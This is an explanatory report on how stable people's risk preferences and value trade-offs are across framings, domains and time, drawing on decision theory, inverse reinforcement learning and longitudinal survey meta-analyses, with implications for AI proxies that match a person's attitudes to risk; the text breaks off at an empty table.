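# How stable people's risk preferences and value trade-offs are across situations and framings, and what this means for systems built to match them

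## Risk preferences, value trade-offs and what it means for them to be stable

Risk preference is how willing a person is to take an option with uncertain outcomes instead of a safer one. A value trade-off is a choice in which more of one valued thing means less of another, such as between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Economists and psychologists have measured both for decades but still disagree about how much either is a fixed feature of a person.

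Dana, an invented but not unusual person, buys full insurance on her house and rides a motorcycle to work. When a doctor asks her to imagine a serious illness, she chooses surgery if the doctor quotes the share of patients who survive it, but declines if the doctor quotes the share who die, although both figures describe the same operation. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), patients, graduate students and physicians all favoured surgery for lung cancer more when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying. An engineer who wants to build a software agent that decides as Dana would has to work out whether it should copy her caution about her house or her willingness to ride a motorcycle, and which answer about surgery reflects what she really prefers.

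Some of this is easy to explain. Dana may think motorcycles are safe. Perceived risk, or how dangerous or uncertain a person believes an option to be, is separate from how much that person minds the risk. She may also be cautious in one domain, or area of life, and bold in another. The surgery answers are harder to explain, because only the framing, or the description of the choice, changed, while the outcomes and their probabilities stayed the same. Situation, domain and framing together make up the context of a choice.

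### Utility and the price of a gamble

In this literature, a lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, so going without insurance and buying a scratch card are both lotteries. A lottery's expected value is the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* (O'Donoghue and Somerville, 2018) uses an insurance example that would suit Dana. She faces a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000, and full cover costs $600. Her expected loss is 0.05 × $10,000, or $500, so the policy leaves her $100 worse off on average. If she buys it anyway, she is risk averse, meaning she will give up some expected value to avoid the risk.

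Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. In the standard model, expected utility theory, people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before it, the person is risk averse. Say a coin flip pays Dana $100 or $200, so that its expected value is $150, and say her utility is the natural logarithm of the prize. The flip then has an expected utility of ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 200, which is about 4.95. The sure amount with that same utility is √(100 × 200), or about $141. This is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble. She would swap the flip for $142 and keep it if the offer were $140. (The sum treats the prize as all the money she has. Adding her savings would push the answer up towards $150.)

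The logarithm belongs to a family of utility curves with one adjustable number, which Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, write as φ:

u(x) = x^(1−φ) / (1−φ), with u(x) = ln x when φ = 1

A higher φ means more risk aversion. The coin flip is worth the same as a sure $150 at φ = 0, $146 at 0.5, $141 at 1, $133 at 2 and $126 at 3. Researchers work in the other direction and infer φ from people's choices. If someone prefers the flip to a sure $140 but prefers a sure $145 to the flip, φ is between roughly 0.6 and 1.2. Those two choices can't narrow it further, and a "measured" risk preference is very often a range like this.

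Some accounts treat caution as an attitude to risk that is separate from the utility curve. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one. Both think they have an even chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of one at the dull restaurant. Nate takes the chance and Kate does not. Since they agree on every value and probability, on this account they differ in their attitude to risk itself. Kate's choice can also be explained by saying that she values reliability and including that in her utilities. The two explanations can lead to different predictions about her next choice, because a taste for reliable restaurants would carry over to different situations than a general dislike of gambling would.

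### What prospect theory adds

Expected utility theory cannot explain Dana's change of mind about surgery, because it requires the same outcomes with the same probabilities to get the same value however the doctor words them. Prospect theory can explain it. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) introduced the theory, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often what they have now, rather than their final holdings. They are loss averse, so a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

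In an example from O'Donoghue and Somerville, a person's choice changes with her reference point while her loss aversion stays the same. Dana can have $10 for sure, or an even chance of $0 or $22. Suppose losing a dollar counts twice as much for her as gaining one. If she measures from what she had before the offer, neither option can bring a loss, so she takes the gamble because its average of $11 is more than $10. If she already thinks of the $10 as hers, the gamble becomes an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $12. Its value is then ½ × 12 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −4, so she keeps the $10.

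Probability weighting can explain why Dana buys the insurance. If she treats a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000 as though it were 8 percent, the expected loss seems like $800, and paying $600 looks cheap. Kahneman and Tversky thought the same overweighting might help explain why people gamble, so a person could buy both a policy and a lottery ticket without their preferences changing. The later paper reports a fourfold pattern along these lines, in which people avoid risk when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, and seek it when gains are unlikely or losses are likely.

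On this account, something in Dana does stay constant, but we have to know her reference point to predict her choice. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that they had no formal theory of how people frame a choice.

### Value trade-offs and exchange rates

Some choices are hard even when nothing about them is uncertain, because the options are good in different ways. Advanced cancer of the larynx used to force such a choice. Surgery gave patients better odds of survival but took away their normal speech. Radiation preserved the voice, and 30 to 40 percent of patients who chose it were alive after three years. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 managers, all healthy, and concluded that about 20 percent of them would choose radiation to keep their voices. That is about seven people imagining an illness they did not have, so the percentage deserves little weight.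 But the study shows how much people can differ over a trade-off when they face the same medical facts.

An exchange rate measures such a choice by how much of one valued thing a person will give up for a unit of another. Suppose Dana finds eight years of life with her voice as good as ten years without it. She would give up two years of life for eight years of speech, or three months of life per year of speech. Someone who would accept no fewer than nine years with their voice would give up only about six weeks per year of speech. The rate can depend on the starting amount. If Dana had only two years left to live, she might refuse to give up even one month. So when a study reports that a person's exchange rate changed, it matters whether the researchers asked about the same starting amounts.

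### Four senses of "stable"

People who call a preference stable can mean at least four things:

- A person gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions.
- People keep their places relative to one another, so the most cautious person this year is the most cautious next year. This is rank-order stability.
- The average level in a group stays where it was.
- The fitted parameter, such as φ, comes out the same when researchers estimate it again, perhaps from quite different choices.

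Economists and personality psychologists start from different items on this list. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) explains that economic theory requires each individual's preference to stay constant, so any change in the measurements must be error. Personality psychologists look for a stable rank order between people and expect levels to drift. She proposes a middle way that treats a person's risk preference as a distribution. Its average moves gradually towards caution with age and can shift suddenly after something like a financial crisis, while stress and passing emotions make single choices vary around it.

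The next table gives the certainty equivalents of Dana and two other invented people for the $100-or-$200 coin flip, with two versions of what might happen a year later.

| | First year | Second year, everyone more cautious | Second year, places changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | $146 | $141 | $133 |
| Dana | $141 | $133 | $146 |
| Carlos | $133 | $126 | $141 |
| Average | $140 | $133 | $140 |

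In the version where everyone grows more cautious, the rank order stays the same, with Amir still the boldest and Carlos the most careful. But everyone's level of risk-taking has dropped, and φ has risen from 0.5 to 1 for Amir, from 1 to 2 for Dana and from 2 to 3 for Carlos. In the version where people change places, the average stays the same but everyone's position changes. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, make the same point with intelligence. People keep their rank on intelligence tests for decades, but a sleepless night or old age can lower everyone's score.

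Holzmeister and Stefan point out that choices in two tasks can have a perfect rank correlation while the underlying preferences differ dramatically, and that perfectly stable preferences can produce a weak correlation. This is partly because tasks are coarse. Three people with φ at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 would all take $145 over the coin flip and the flip over $140, so a task built from those two questions could not rank them. Holzmeister and Stefan also argue that calling two choices inconsistent requires a theory that connects them. A researcher who compares fitted values of φ across two tasks assumes that both tasks elicit the same preference, and can test that assumption only by assuming that the preference is stable.

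Real data show that risk preferences can be stable in one sense and less stable in another. In *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2019) had Danish adults choose between lotteries in the autumn of 2009 and invited them back for a second round within about a year. The average Dane was risk averse both times. For individuals, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.36 under expected utility and 0.69 under a rival model that also allows uneven probability weights. Both analyses used the same people and the same choices, so a figure for the stability of a parameter depends on the model and should be reported with it.

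### Correlation and reliability

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. In the table, first-year scores correlate at about 0.98 with scores from the year in which everyone grew more cautious, and at −0.5 with scores from the year in which people's places in the ranking changed. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, a person who was bolder than 84 people in 100 the first time would, on average, be bolder than only about 69 the second time.

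A test-retest correlation compares the scores of the same people taking the same measure at two times. A correlation between different measures of supposedly the same thing is evidence of convergent validity. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 over a week or two as a customary standard for retests, and 0.5 as the minimum for two measures meant to capture the same construct.

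Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, sort measures of risk preference into three kinds. These are propensity questions ("are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?"), frequency questions (how many drinks in the past seven days) and behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst. Only the behavioural tasks give everyone the same opportunity to take a risk; someone who never drives, for example, has no speeding to report.

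Every measure also contains noise from misread questions, slips and moods. Reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error, limits how high the test-retest correlation can be. If 40 percent of the differences are noise, reliability is 0.6, and people who had not changed at all would still produce a correlation of only 0.6 between two sittings. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability corrects for this, so an observed 0.48 on a measure with reliability 0.6 implies an underlying correlation of 0.8. A low retest correlation can therefore mean that people changed or that the measure was unreliable, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

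### Matching a system to a person

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and carry out tasks. A prompt is the text a user or developer gives the model to work from. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which changes the model itself. To get a model that decides as a particular person would, a developer can prompt it, fine-tune it, or try several models and select the closest. This report calls the result a matched system, and calls the measured tendencies it is meant to match, such as risk aversion, attributes. A US military research programme has tried this approach for battlefield triage, the decision about which casualties to treat first.

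Clatterbuck and colleagues separate two aims a developer might have. A proxy agent represents its user and should reproduce that user's attitude to risk, so Nate's agent would try for the fashionable restaurant and Kate's would book the dull one. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good outcomes, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within tight limits. For proxies, they consider imitation learning (training on records of what the user did), prompting with direct instructions, and preference modelling (fitting a model to the user's choices and using it to steer the agent). All three need data on the user, and those data come from a particular context, so Dana's insurance records and her answers to a questionnaire might well yield two different agents.

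The four senses of stability are not equally useful here, because an agent that acts for one person has to get that person's level of risk tolerance right. Suppose a developer fits a proxy to Dana in the first year of the table, when the coin flip is worth $141 to her. The proxy correctly declines an offer of $135 for it. A year later, in the version where everyone has grown more cautious, the flip is worth $133 to Dana and she would gladly take $135, but the proxy still declines. The change wouldn't affect a bank that only wanted to sort its customers into bold and careful, because their rank order stayed the same. Most of the research on stability relies on correlations, which don't measure levels.

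## What formal models say about carrying a preference from one context to another

A proxy fitted to Dana's insurance records will eventually have to decide about something else, such as her pension. Whether the records are any guide depends on Dana and on which theory of choice the developer believes. Under expected utility theory, a risk preference always carries over across domains. Other theories allow it to change, and a recent one includes a test for where it does.

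### Interchangeable prizes

In expected utility theory, a prize affects the value of a gamble only through its utility. If Dana finds a week in Rome exactly as good as $3,000, both have the same utility, and she should not mind which of them a gamble offers. So a researcher who has measured her risk aversion over money once can predict her choices among gambles on any prizes, given what each prize is worth to her in money when she gets it for certain.

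The theory does allow Dana to look more cautious about some things than others. She might refuse to stake one week of holiday on a coin flip for two, yet happily stake $1,000 on a flip for $2,000, because a second week off is worth little to her. But then she would also pay little for a second week when no risk was involved, so the researcher would already know how little she values it.

Economists state the property as an axiom that two equally good sure things stay equally good when each is mixed with the same lottery. Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, prove that under any theory with this axiom, people are equally averse to risk in every domain once the prizes are matched for value. The proof starts with a coin flip between a trip to Rome and a cheaper trip, then replaces each trip in turn with an equally good sum of money. By the axiom, neither replacement changes how good the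 gamble is, so the gamble on trips is as good as the gamble on money.

Like expected utility, natural extensions of rank-dependent utility satisfy the axiom. In these models, the weight on an outcome depends on where it ranks among the possible outcomes. This kind of probability weighting therefore can't explain why someone takes risks with holidays but avoids them with equally valuable sums of money.

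### A separate risk attitude for each domain

Dillenberger and Lu's main example is a person who finds a trip to Rome as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. With money this person is risk neutral, meaning that only the expected value matters, so a coin flip between $3,000 and $2,800 is worth $2,900. By the swapping argument, a coin flip between Rome and Barcelona is also worth $2,900, and a sure trip to New York beats it. But the person picks the coin flip, and explains that uncertainty about cities is easier to tolerate than uncertainty about money. Dillenberger and Lu think such preferences are realistic, and point to travel firms that reveal the destination only shortly before departure. (Customers of those firms may simply enjoy a surprise.)

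Under one formal definition, a person is more "pure risk averse" in one domain than in another if they like its gambles less when the probabilities are the same and they would value the prizes equally if sure to get them. Matching the prizes this way separates their attitude to risk from how much they value the outcomes. Studies that compare caution across insurance markets usually can't separate the two.

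Their formula for the value of a lottery gives each domain its own curve, written here as g:

V = P₁ × g₁⁻¹(average of g₁(u) in domain 1) + P₂ × g₂⁻¹(average of g₂(u) in domain 2) + …

P₁ is the chance that the prize comes from domain 1, and u is the utility of a prize received for certain. Within each domain, we apply that domain's curve to the utilities, average the results using each prize's probability given that the prize comes from that domain, and then invert the curve. This gives the domain's certainty equivalent in units of utility. We then average the certainty equivalents across domains, weighting each by its domain's P. A curve that flattens makes the person cautious in that domain, one that steepens makes them bold, and a straight line makes them neutral.

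For the traveller, u is 0 at $2,800, 0.75 at $2,950 and 1 at $3,000. The function g is a straight line for money and g(t) = t⁴ for city trips. The coin flip between Rome and Barcelona averages ½ × 1⁴ + ½ × 0⁴ = ½ on the city-trip curve. Inverting g gives the fourth root of ½, about 0.84, which is more than New York's 0.75. The flip is worth about $2,968.

The domains need not match ordinary categories. The same traveller values a trip to the Rockies at $3,000, a trip to the Alps at $2,800, and a coin flip between them at $2,900. Mountain trips are therefore in the same domain as money, and only city trips are in a separate one. A flip between Rome and the Alps involves two domains, so the formula averages 1 and 0, and the flip is worth $2,900. That is $68 less than the flip between Rome and Barcelona, even though the traveller finds Barcelona and the Alps equally attractive.

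### A test for whether a risk measure is portable

Dillenberger and Lu recover the domains from a person's choices, so nobody has to specify them in advance. Their test for whether two prizes share a domain uses a third prize. It takes two gambles over the three prizes that the person finds equally good, and mixes each with the same chance of the third prize. If the person remains indifferent for every such pair of gambles, every mixture and every possible third prize, the two original prizes are "related". They prove that, outside some knife-edge cases, two prizes are related exactly when they share a domain.

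We can apply part of this test to the traveller, who values Rome and $3,000 equally. A gamble with equal chances of Rome and Barcelona is worth $2,968 to the traveller, while one with equal chances of $3,000 and Barcelona is worth $2,900. The traveller is no longer indifferent, so Rome and money belong to different domains. The Rockies and $3,000 would pass the same test.

This gives a criterion for when a measurement can be carried from one context to another. Suppose an analyst has estimated someone's risk aversion from their health insurance choices and wants to predict how they will invest. The analyst may use the estimate if the outcomes involved are related, but otherwise has to measure risk aversion again in the new domain. Domains differ from person to person, so the estimate might carry over for Dana but not for Amir.

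In practice, the test requires exact indifference across infinitely many mixtures, but people's answers contain noise, so a researcher could only look for clear failures. The test also requires choices over gambles that mix prizes from both contexts, so a developer with no data from the new context can't run it.

The model leaves out several things that matter for Dana. It takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't account for perceived risk. It treats two descriptions of the same prizes and probabilities as the same lottery, so it can't explain why she changes her mind about surgery. It describes how a person groups prizes but not why. It assumes expected utility within each domain, but Dillenberger and Lu acknowledge a conflicting holiday experiment, in which some people preferred one destination to another but liked a coin flip between the two better than either. Their symmetry axiom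 also prevents a person's attitude to risk from depending on which domain contains the better prize. *Pure Risk* is theoretical and its traveller is invented, so we don't yet know how many domains real people have.

### The same choice from different causes

Dillenberger and Lu assume that the person knows the odds. Outside a laboratory, an observer often can't be sure of that and may not be able to tell from the person's choices alone.

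Suppose someone pays $60 to insure against a $1,000 loss that has a 5 percent chance of happening. We can't tell from the purchase alone whether they dislike risk or overestimate the chance of loss. The expected loss is $50, so they may be paying extra to avoid risk. Someone with $3,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, for example, would pay up to about $60.20. But a risk-neutral buyer would also be willing to pay $60 if they believed the chance of loss was at least 6 percent.

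If both buyers are told the true figure, the risk-averse buyer renews the policy, and the risk-neutral buyer drops it if they believe the figure. They would also choose differently if offered either a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing, or a sure $480. The risk-averse buyer would take the $480, because the flip is worth only about $464 to them, while the risk-neutral buyer would refuse anything less than $500. A proxy that had matched both buyers perfectly on insurance would therefore get one of them wrong on the coin flip.

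A third buyer might know that the chance is 5 percent but still treat it as 6 percent, as prospect theory allows. This buyer would keep the policy after hearing the figure, so an observer could not tell from the renewal alone whether the utility curve or the decision weight caused it.

Knowing what someone wants may not be enough to predict their choices in a new context if their beliefs are unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned the exact effects of both on its current patients, where treatment A works for 60 percent and treatment B for 40 percent. It then moves to patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper gives two causal models that fit the original data equally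 well but differ about these new patients. In the first, A works for 80 percent of them and B for 20 percent. In the second, A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent. An observer can't know which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much a system's past behaviour narrows down which treatment it will choose in a new setting. They use the gap between the two treatments' expected success, as estimated by the system, which can run from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other one is above zero. In the example, the lowest possible gaps are −0.4 in one direction and −0.8 in the other, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Observing the system in several environments tightens these limits. But if the system is told only that something in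 its environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. These results assume that the system maximises expected utility and knows the effects of its actions in the old setting. When Bellot and colleagues allowed for slight errors in that knowledge, the limits widened to −0.55 and −0.88.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. The goals are represented as a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent can take. The behaviour is represented as a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the traditional argument for recovering the reward instead of copying the policy. Even a small change in the environment, such as more randomness in the outcomes of actions, can make a copied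 policy useless, while the reward still applies.

That is true of the agent's real reward, but several rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards can't be distinguished using various kinds of data. The ambiguity is often harmless if the environment stays the same, because with most of the data sources they study, all the remaining rewards have the same best policies. But in a new environment, wherever actions have different consequences from before, optimising the learned reward could lead to almost any behaviour.

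*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with an agent walking on a grid. The floor is slippery, so an agent that steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of those landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for a step to the right. If the rewards for steps to the left have the opposite signs, the two functions give the same average reward in every direction, so watching the agent on this floor can't show which one it has. Once the floor is dry and every step goes straight, the agent goes right under the first function and left under the second.

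A change in patience can do the same. Suppose an agent values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its size now, and can reach its goal directly or by a two-step detour. If we add 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the second, the changes cancel, because 0.9 × 100 is 90, and the agent behaves as before. But an agent that values a reward one step later at 0.8 of its size would gain 90 − 80 = 10 from the detour, which might be enough to change its route. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in patience, or in how actions turn out, removes the guarantee. A change in where the agent starts does not remove it, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

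These worst-case results show that transfer can fail, but not how often it does. A reward for missing the square one aimed at is odd, and a learner that favoured simple rewards would probably reject it. Skalse and Abate suggest that this kind of restriction could give guarantees that hold with high probability. The slippery-floor problem also disappears if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, and not on where the agent lands. But the results may also understate the difficulty, because the proofs assume unlimited data, which no developer has, and the standard models of behaviour they cover leave out human risk aversion.

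One response is to observe people in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that makes no difference to behaviour, such as whether every reward is doubled, from ambiguity that a well-chosen new environment would remove. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, for agents whose choices follow a particular noisy pattern. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the observations can come from one person whose circumstances change, provided that their goals stay the same.

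That condition is a problem here, because we can't assume Dana's preferences are the same in both contexts when we're trying to find out whether they differ. The 2021 theorem is still useful because it also covers the case where no single reward fits both environments. Finding none would be evidence that Dana wants different things in each, or that the model of how she chooses is wrong. Small errors can also cause problems. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of a learned reward that makes the behaviour in two environments look nearly optimal but does very badly in a third.

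### When the person makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how a person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour. If Dana buys insurance, she may hate losing money and plan sensibly, or she may love losing money and always pick the worst way of getting what she wants. Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because both explanations can fit whatever she does next.

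Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that Dana wants nothing and just follows a fixed list of actions. Another is that her only goal is to do exactly what she does. An explanation in which she wants the opposite of what a sensible one says, and chooses the actions that serve those wants worst, is only slightly longer than the sensible one. These results hold for what they call reasonable programming languages, which excludes languages rigged to make one answer short.

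The other half of their case is weaker. It requires the explanation that people would accept to be longer than the absurd ones, which they argue for but don't prove. They point out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. But an intricate explanation can still be the shortest way to generate intricate behaviour. A similar argument would count against finding the laws of physics by looking for simple ones, so the argument seems too strong. Still, the backwards explanation is so close in length to the sensible one that a preference for simplicity could favour one over the other only very slightly.

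They conclude only that inferring what people want requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from observation alone. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program with such assumptions built in, which allows for false beliefs and inconsistency over time and infers them together with an agent's preferences. In one experiment, people explained why an agent had chosen a particular place to eat, and the researchers sorted the explanations into four types. The same three types ranked as most likely for the program and for the people. This is encouraging, but with only four types, it just means that the least likely type was the same for both.

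A developer who only wants to predict Dana's insurance choices can ignore these assumptions, because a good record of past choices is enough. The assumptions matter when the proxy has to act in a new context. There, "Dana overestimates the chance of a fire" and "Dana dislikes risk" lead to different decisions, so someone has to choose between the two explanations.

### Four sources of difference

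Statisticians approach transfer from another direction. They measure many people in several contexts and estimate how much of the pattern carries over, whatever its cause. Each score is a sum:

score = overall average + person + context + person-by-context + error

Suppose the scores measure willingness to take risks. The person part is how bold Dana is in general. The context part is how much bolder people are on average in one context than in another. The person-by-context part is how Dana differs in a given context from what those two parts would predict. For example, she might be far bolder on a motorcycle than her general boldness and other people's riding would suggest. Error is measurement noise.

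The context part shifts everyone by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they rank, and a developer can estimate it by testing other people in the new context. Asking more questions averages out the error. The person-by-context part is what limits how well a proxy works in a new context, because a hundred more questions about Dana's house would measure her attitude to houses very precisely but still not show how she rides.

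As an invented example, suppose that the person part accounts for 20 percent of the variance in scores, context for 10, person-by-context for 30 and error for 40. The correlation between people's scores in two contexts is the person part divided by everything that varies between people, or 20 / (20 + 30 + 40), which is 0.22. Perfect measures would remove the error and raise the correlation to 20 / (20 + 30), or 0.40. A better questionnaire could not raise it further, but measuring more contexts could. If the developer measured each person perfectly in four contexts and averaged the scores, the average's correlation with a fifth context would be about 0.54, provided that the fifth was no more unusual than the others.

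A study that tests each person once per context can't separate person-by-context differences from error, because both appear as unexpectedly high or low scores. Separating them requires repeating the test within each context.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

The correction for a retest correlation extends to two different measures, with a divisor that combines both reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

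Suppose a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.60 and a gambling task with a reliability of 0.25 correlate at 0.10. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.10 / √(0.60 × 0.25), or about 0.26. The link between the two attributes is still weak, though more than twice as strong as the uncorrected correlation.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the reliabilities used. If the task's reliability were 0.15 instead of 0.25, the corrected correlation would be 0.33, and at 0.40 it would be 0.20. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people's moods affect their scores on both tests in the same way, the observed correlation rises and the correction inflates it further.

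A corrected correlation also overstates how well a developer can predict from the data at hand. The 0.26 is the correlation between people's true attributes, but the developer has only Dana's noisy questionnaire score. To judge how well that score predicts her true attitude in the gambling task, we should correct only for the noise in the task, which gives 0.10 / √0.25, or 0.20.

### What a correlation means for two people

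Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into the chance of getting an order right. Pick two people at random and suppose that Amir was bolder than Dana in the old context. If scores in both contexts follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the chance that he is also bolder in the new one is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. To see where this comes from, take the gap between the two people's scores in each context. The two gaps also follow bell curves and correlate at r, and the order carries over whenever they have the same sign. At r = 0 the chance is one half, the same as guessing.

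The next table gives the result for three correlations. It also covers an easier case, in which one person was bolder than 84 people in 100 in the old context and the other was bolder than only 16. The final column shows how much smaller the typical error is when predicting people's new scores from their old ones rather than guessing the group average for everyone.

| Correlation between contexts | Right order, two people at random | Right order, two people far apart | Reduction in typical error |
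|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 61% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 73% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 97% | 40% |

Ordering random pairs correctly nine times in ten would require a correlation of about 0.95, which is high even for the same test taken twice.

The final column is more relevant for a proxy, which has to get Dana's level right. At a correlation of 0.4, a proxy that carries her old score into the new context makes errors only 8 percent smaller than one that treats her as average. Even that improvement assumes the developer knows the average for the new context, which means testing other people there first.

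## Repeated surveys and batteries of tests on the same people

To know how well Dana's answers in one context predict her choices in another, we need correlations that can't be derived from theory. Researchers have estimated many of them from surveys that ask the same people the same questions over a period of years, and from laboratory sessions in which the same people take many different tests.

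### Telling noise from change

Researchers need many retests at different intervals to separate noise from real change. Noise lowers the correlation between tests however soon people answer again, whereas real change takes time to build up.

Bagaïni and colleagues applied this idea to 33 long-running surveys, which they split by country into 57 samples. The surveys covered 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. For each measure, the researchers correlated people's answers across every pair of survey rounds up to 20 years apart, which gave them 74,264 correlations. They then fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers:

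correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − change × (1 − stabilityᵗ))

"Change" is the share of the reliable differences between people that can shift over time, and "stability" is how much of that share survives each year. Suppose a survey question has a reliability of 0.6, half of the reliable differences can shift, and 80 percent of that half survives each year. The retest correlation would be 0.60 immediately, 0.54 after a year and 0.33 after ten years, and it would never fall below 0.30. For a task with a reliability of 0.25 and the same change and stability, the correlation would start at 0.25 and fall to 0.14 after ten years, even though people would have changed by the same amount.

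The real results look much like this. Change and stability were similar for the three kinds of measure, but reliability was not.

| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability | Lowest and highest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity question | Rating your general willingness to take risks | 0.61 | Work 0.52, recreation 0.66 |
| Frequency question | Cigarettes smoked per day | 0.60 | Ethical 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
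| Behavioural task | Share of risky lotteries chosen | 0.25 | Insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

Tasks are less reliable than the survey questions, even though most tasks combine many choices and most of the survey questions are single items. If errors on different occasions are unrelated, a developer could reach a reliability of 0.8 by averaging a person's answers to a typical propensity question from about three occasions, but would need about twelve sittings of a typical task. The figure for tasks rests on less evidence than the other two, because only about 2 percent of the retest correlations came from tasks.

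The high figure for smoking is probably due in part to addiction, which keeps people's habits constant whatever they think of the risk. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that which survey the data came from explained 18.8 percent of the variation in retest correlations, more than the domain (13.5 percent) or the kind of measure (4.2 percent). They suggest that the quality of data collection may be one reason.

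### Change with age and after shocks

Retest correlations for propensity questions are highest in middle age and lower for the young and the old. Bagaïni and colleagues found the same pattern for drinking, smoking and drug use. Risky driving and unethical behaviour were less stable overall and changed more in young adulthood and midlife. The stability of task results showed no clear pattern with age, but the results are so noisy that a modest pattern would be hard to see. Men and women were about equally stable.

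Average risk-taking also tends to fall from early adulthood onwards, so a proxy fitted to Dana at 22 would probably take more risk than she would want at 40. A developer could correct for the average fall using data on other people, but would need new data on Dana to tell whether her risk-taking had also changed relative to that of her peers.

Disasters can shift risk preferences much faster, but studies have found shifts in opposite directions. *Evolution of Risk Aversion Over Five Years After a Major Natural Disaster* uses choices between hypothetical income streams to compare people hit directly by a tsunami with others nearby. The people hit directly were more willing to take risks at first, but the difference was gone a year later. Beine, Charness and colleagues (2020), in *Shaking Things Up*, were collecting data in Albania when two earthquakes struck. The people affected became more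 risk averse, and the second earthquake added to the effect of the first.

Of the 58 studies of shocks counted in a student thesis (Baumann, 2016), about half found less risk seeking afterwards, a quarter found more, and the rest found no effect or mixed effects. This count ignores the size and quality of each study, but it suggests that shocks don't change people's risk seeking in a consistent direction.

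The effects may not last. Thamarapani and Rockmore (2021), in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, followed households after earthquakes. After one year they found strong effects that differed between men and women, but these had disappeared within eight years. They think recovery efforts helped shorten the effects.

It's also unclear how much of this is a change in preference. Someone who has lost a house has less money and more urgent uses for it, and under expected utility theory that alone can change which gambles look attractive. For a proxy, the timing matters more than the cause, because if a developer collected Dana's answers a month after an earthquake, the proxy could keep acting on them long after she had returned to her old habits.

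### How well different measures agree

The reliabilities compare each measure only with itself. Bagaïni and colleagues also correlated different measures of risk preference with each other, using the 28 surveys that contained at least two. The average correlation was 0.17, which means that if Amir scores as bolder than Dana on one measure, there is about a 55 percent chance that he also does on another.

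Correlations between individual pairs of measures ranged from about −0.2 to 0.8. The next table gives the average correlation for each combination of kinds of measure. Its last column corrects for noise using the average reliabilities above, so it is only a rough guide.

| Measures compared | Average correlation | Roughly corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
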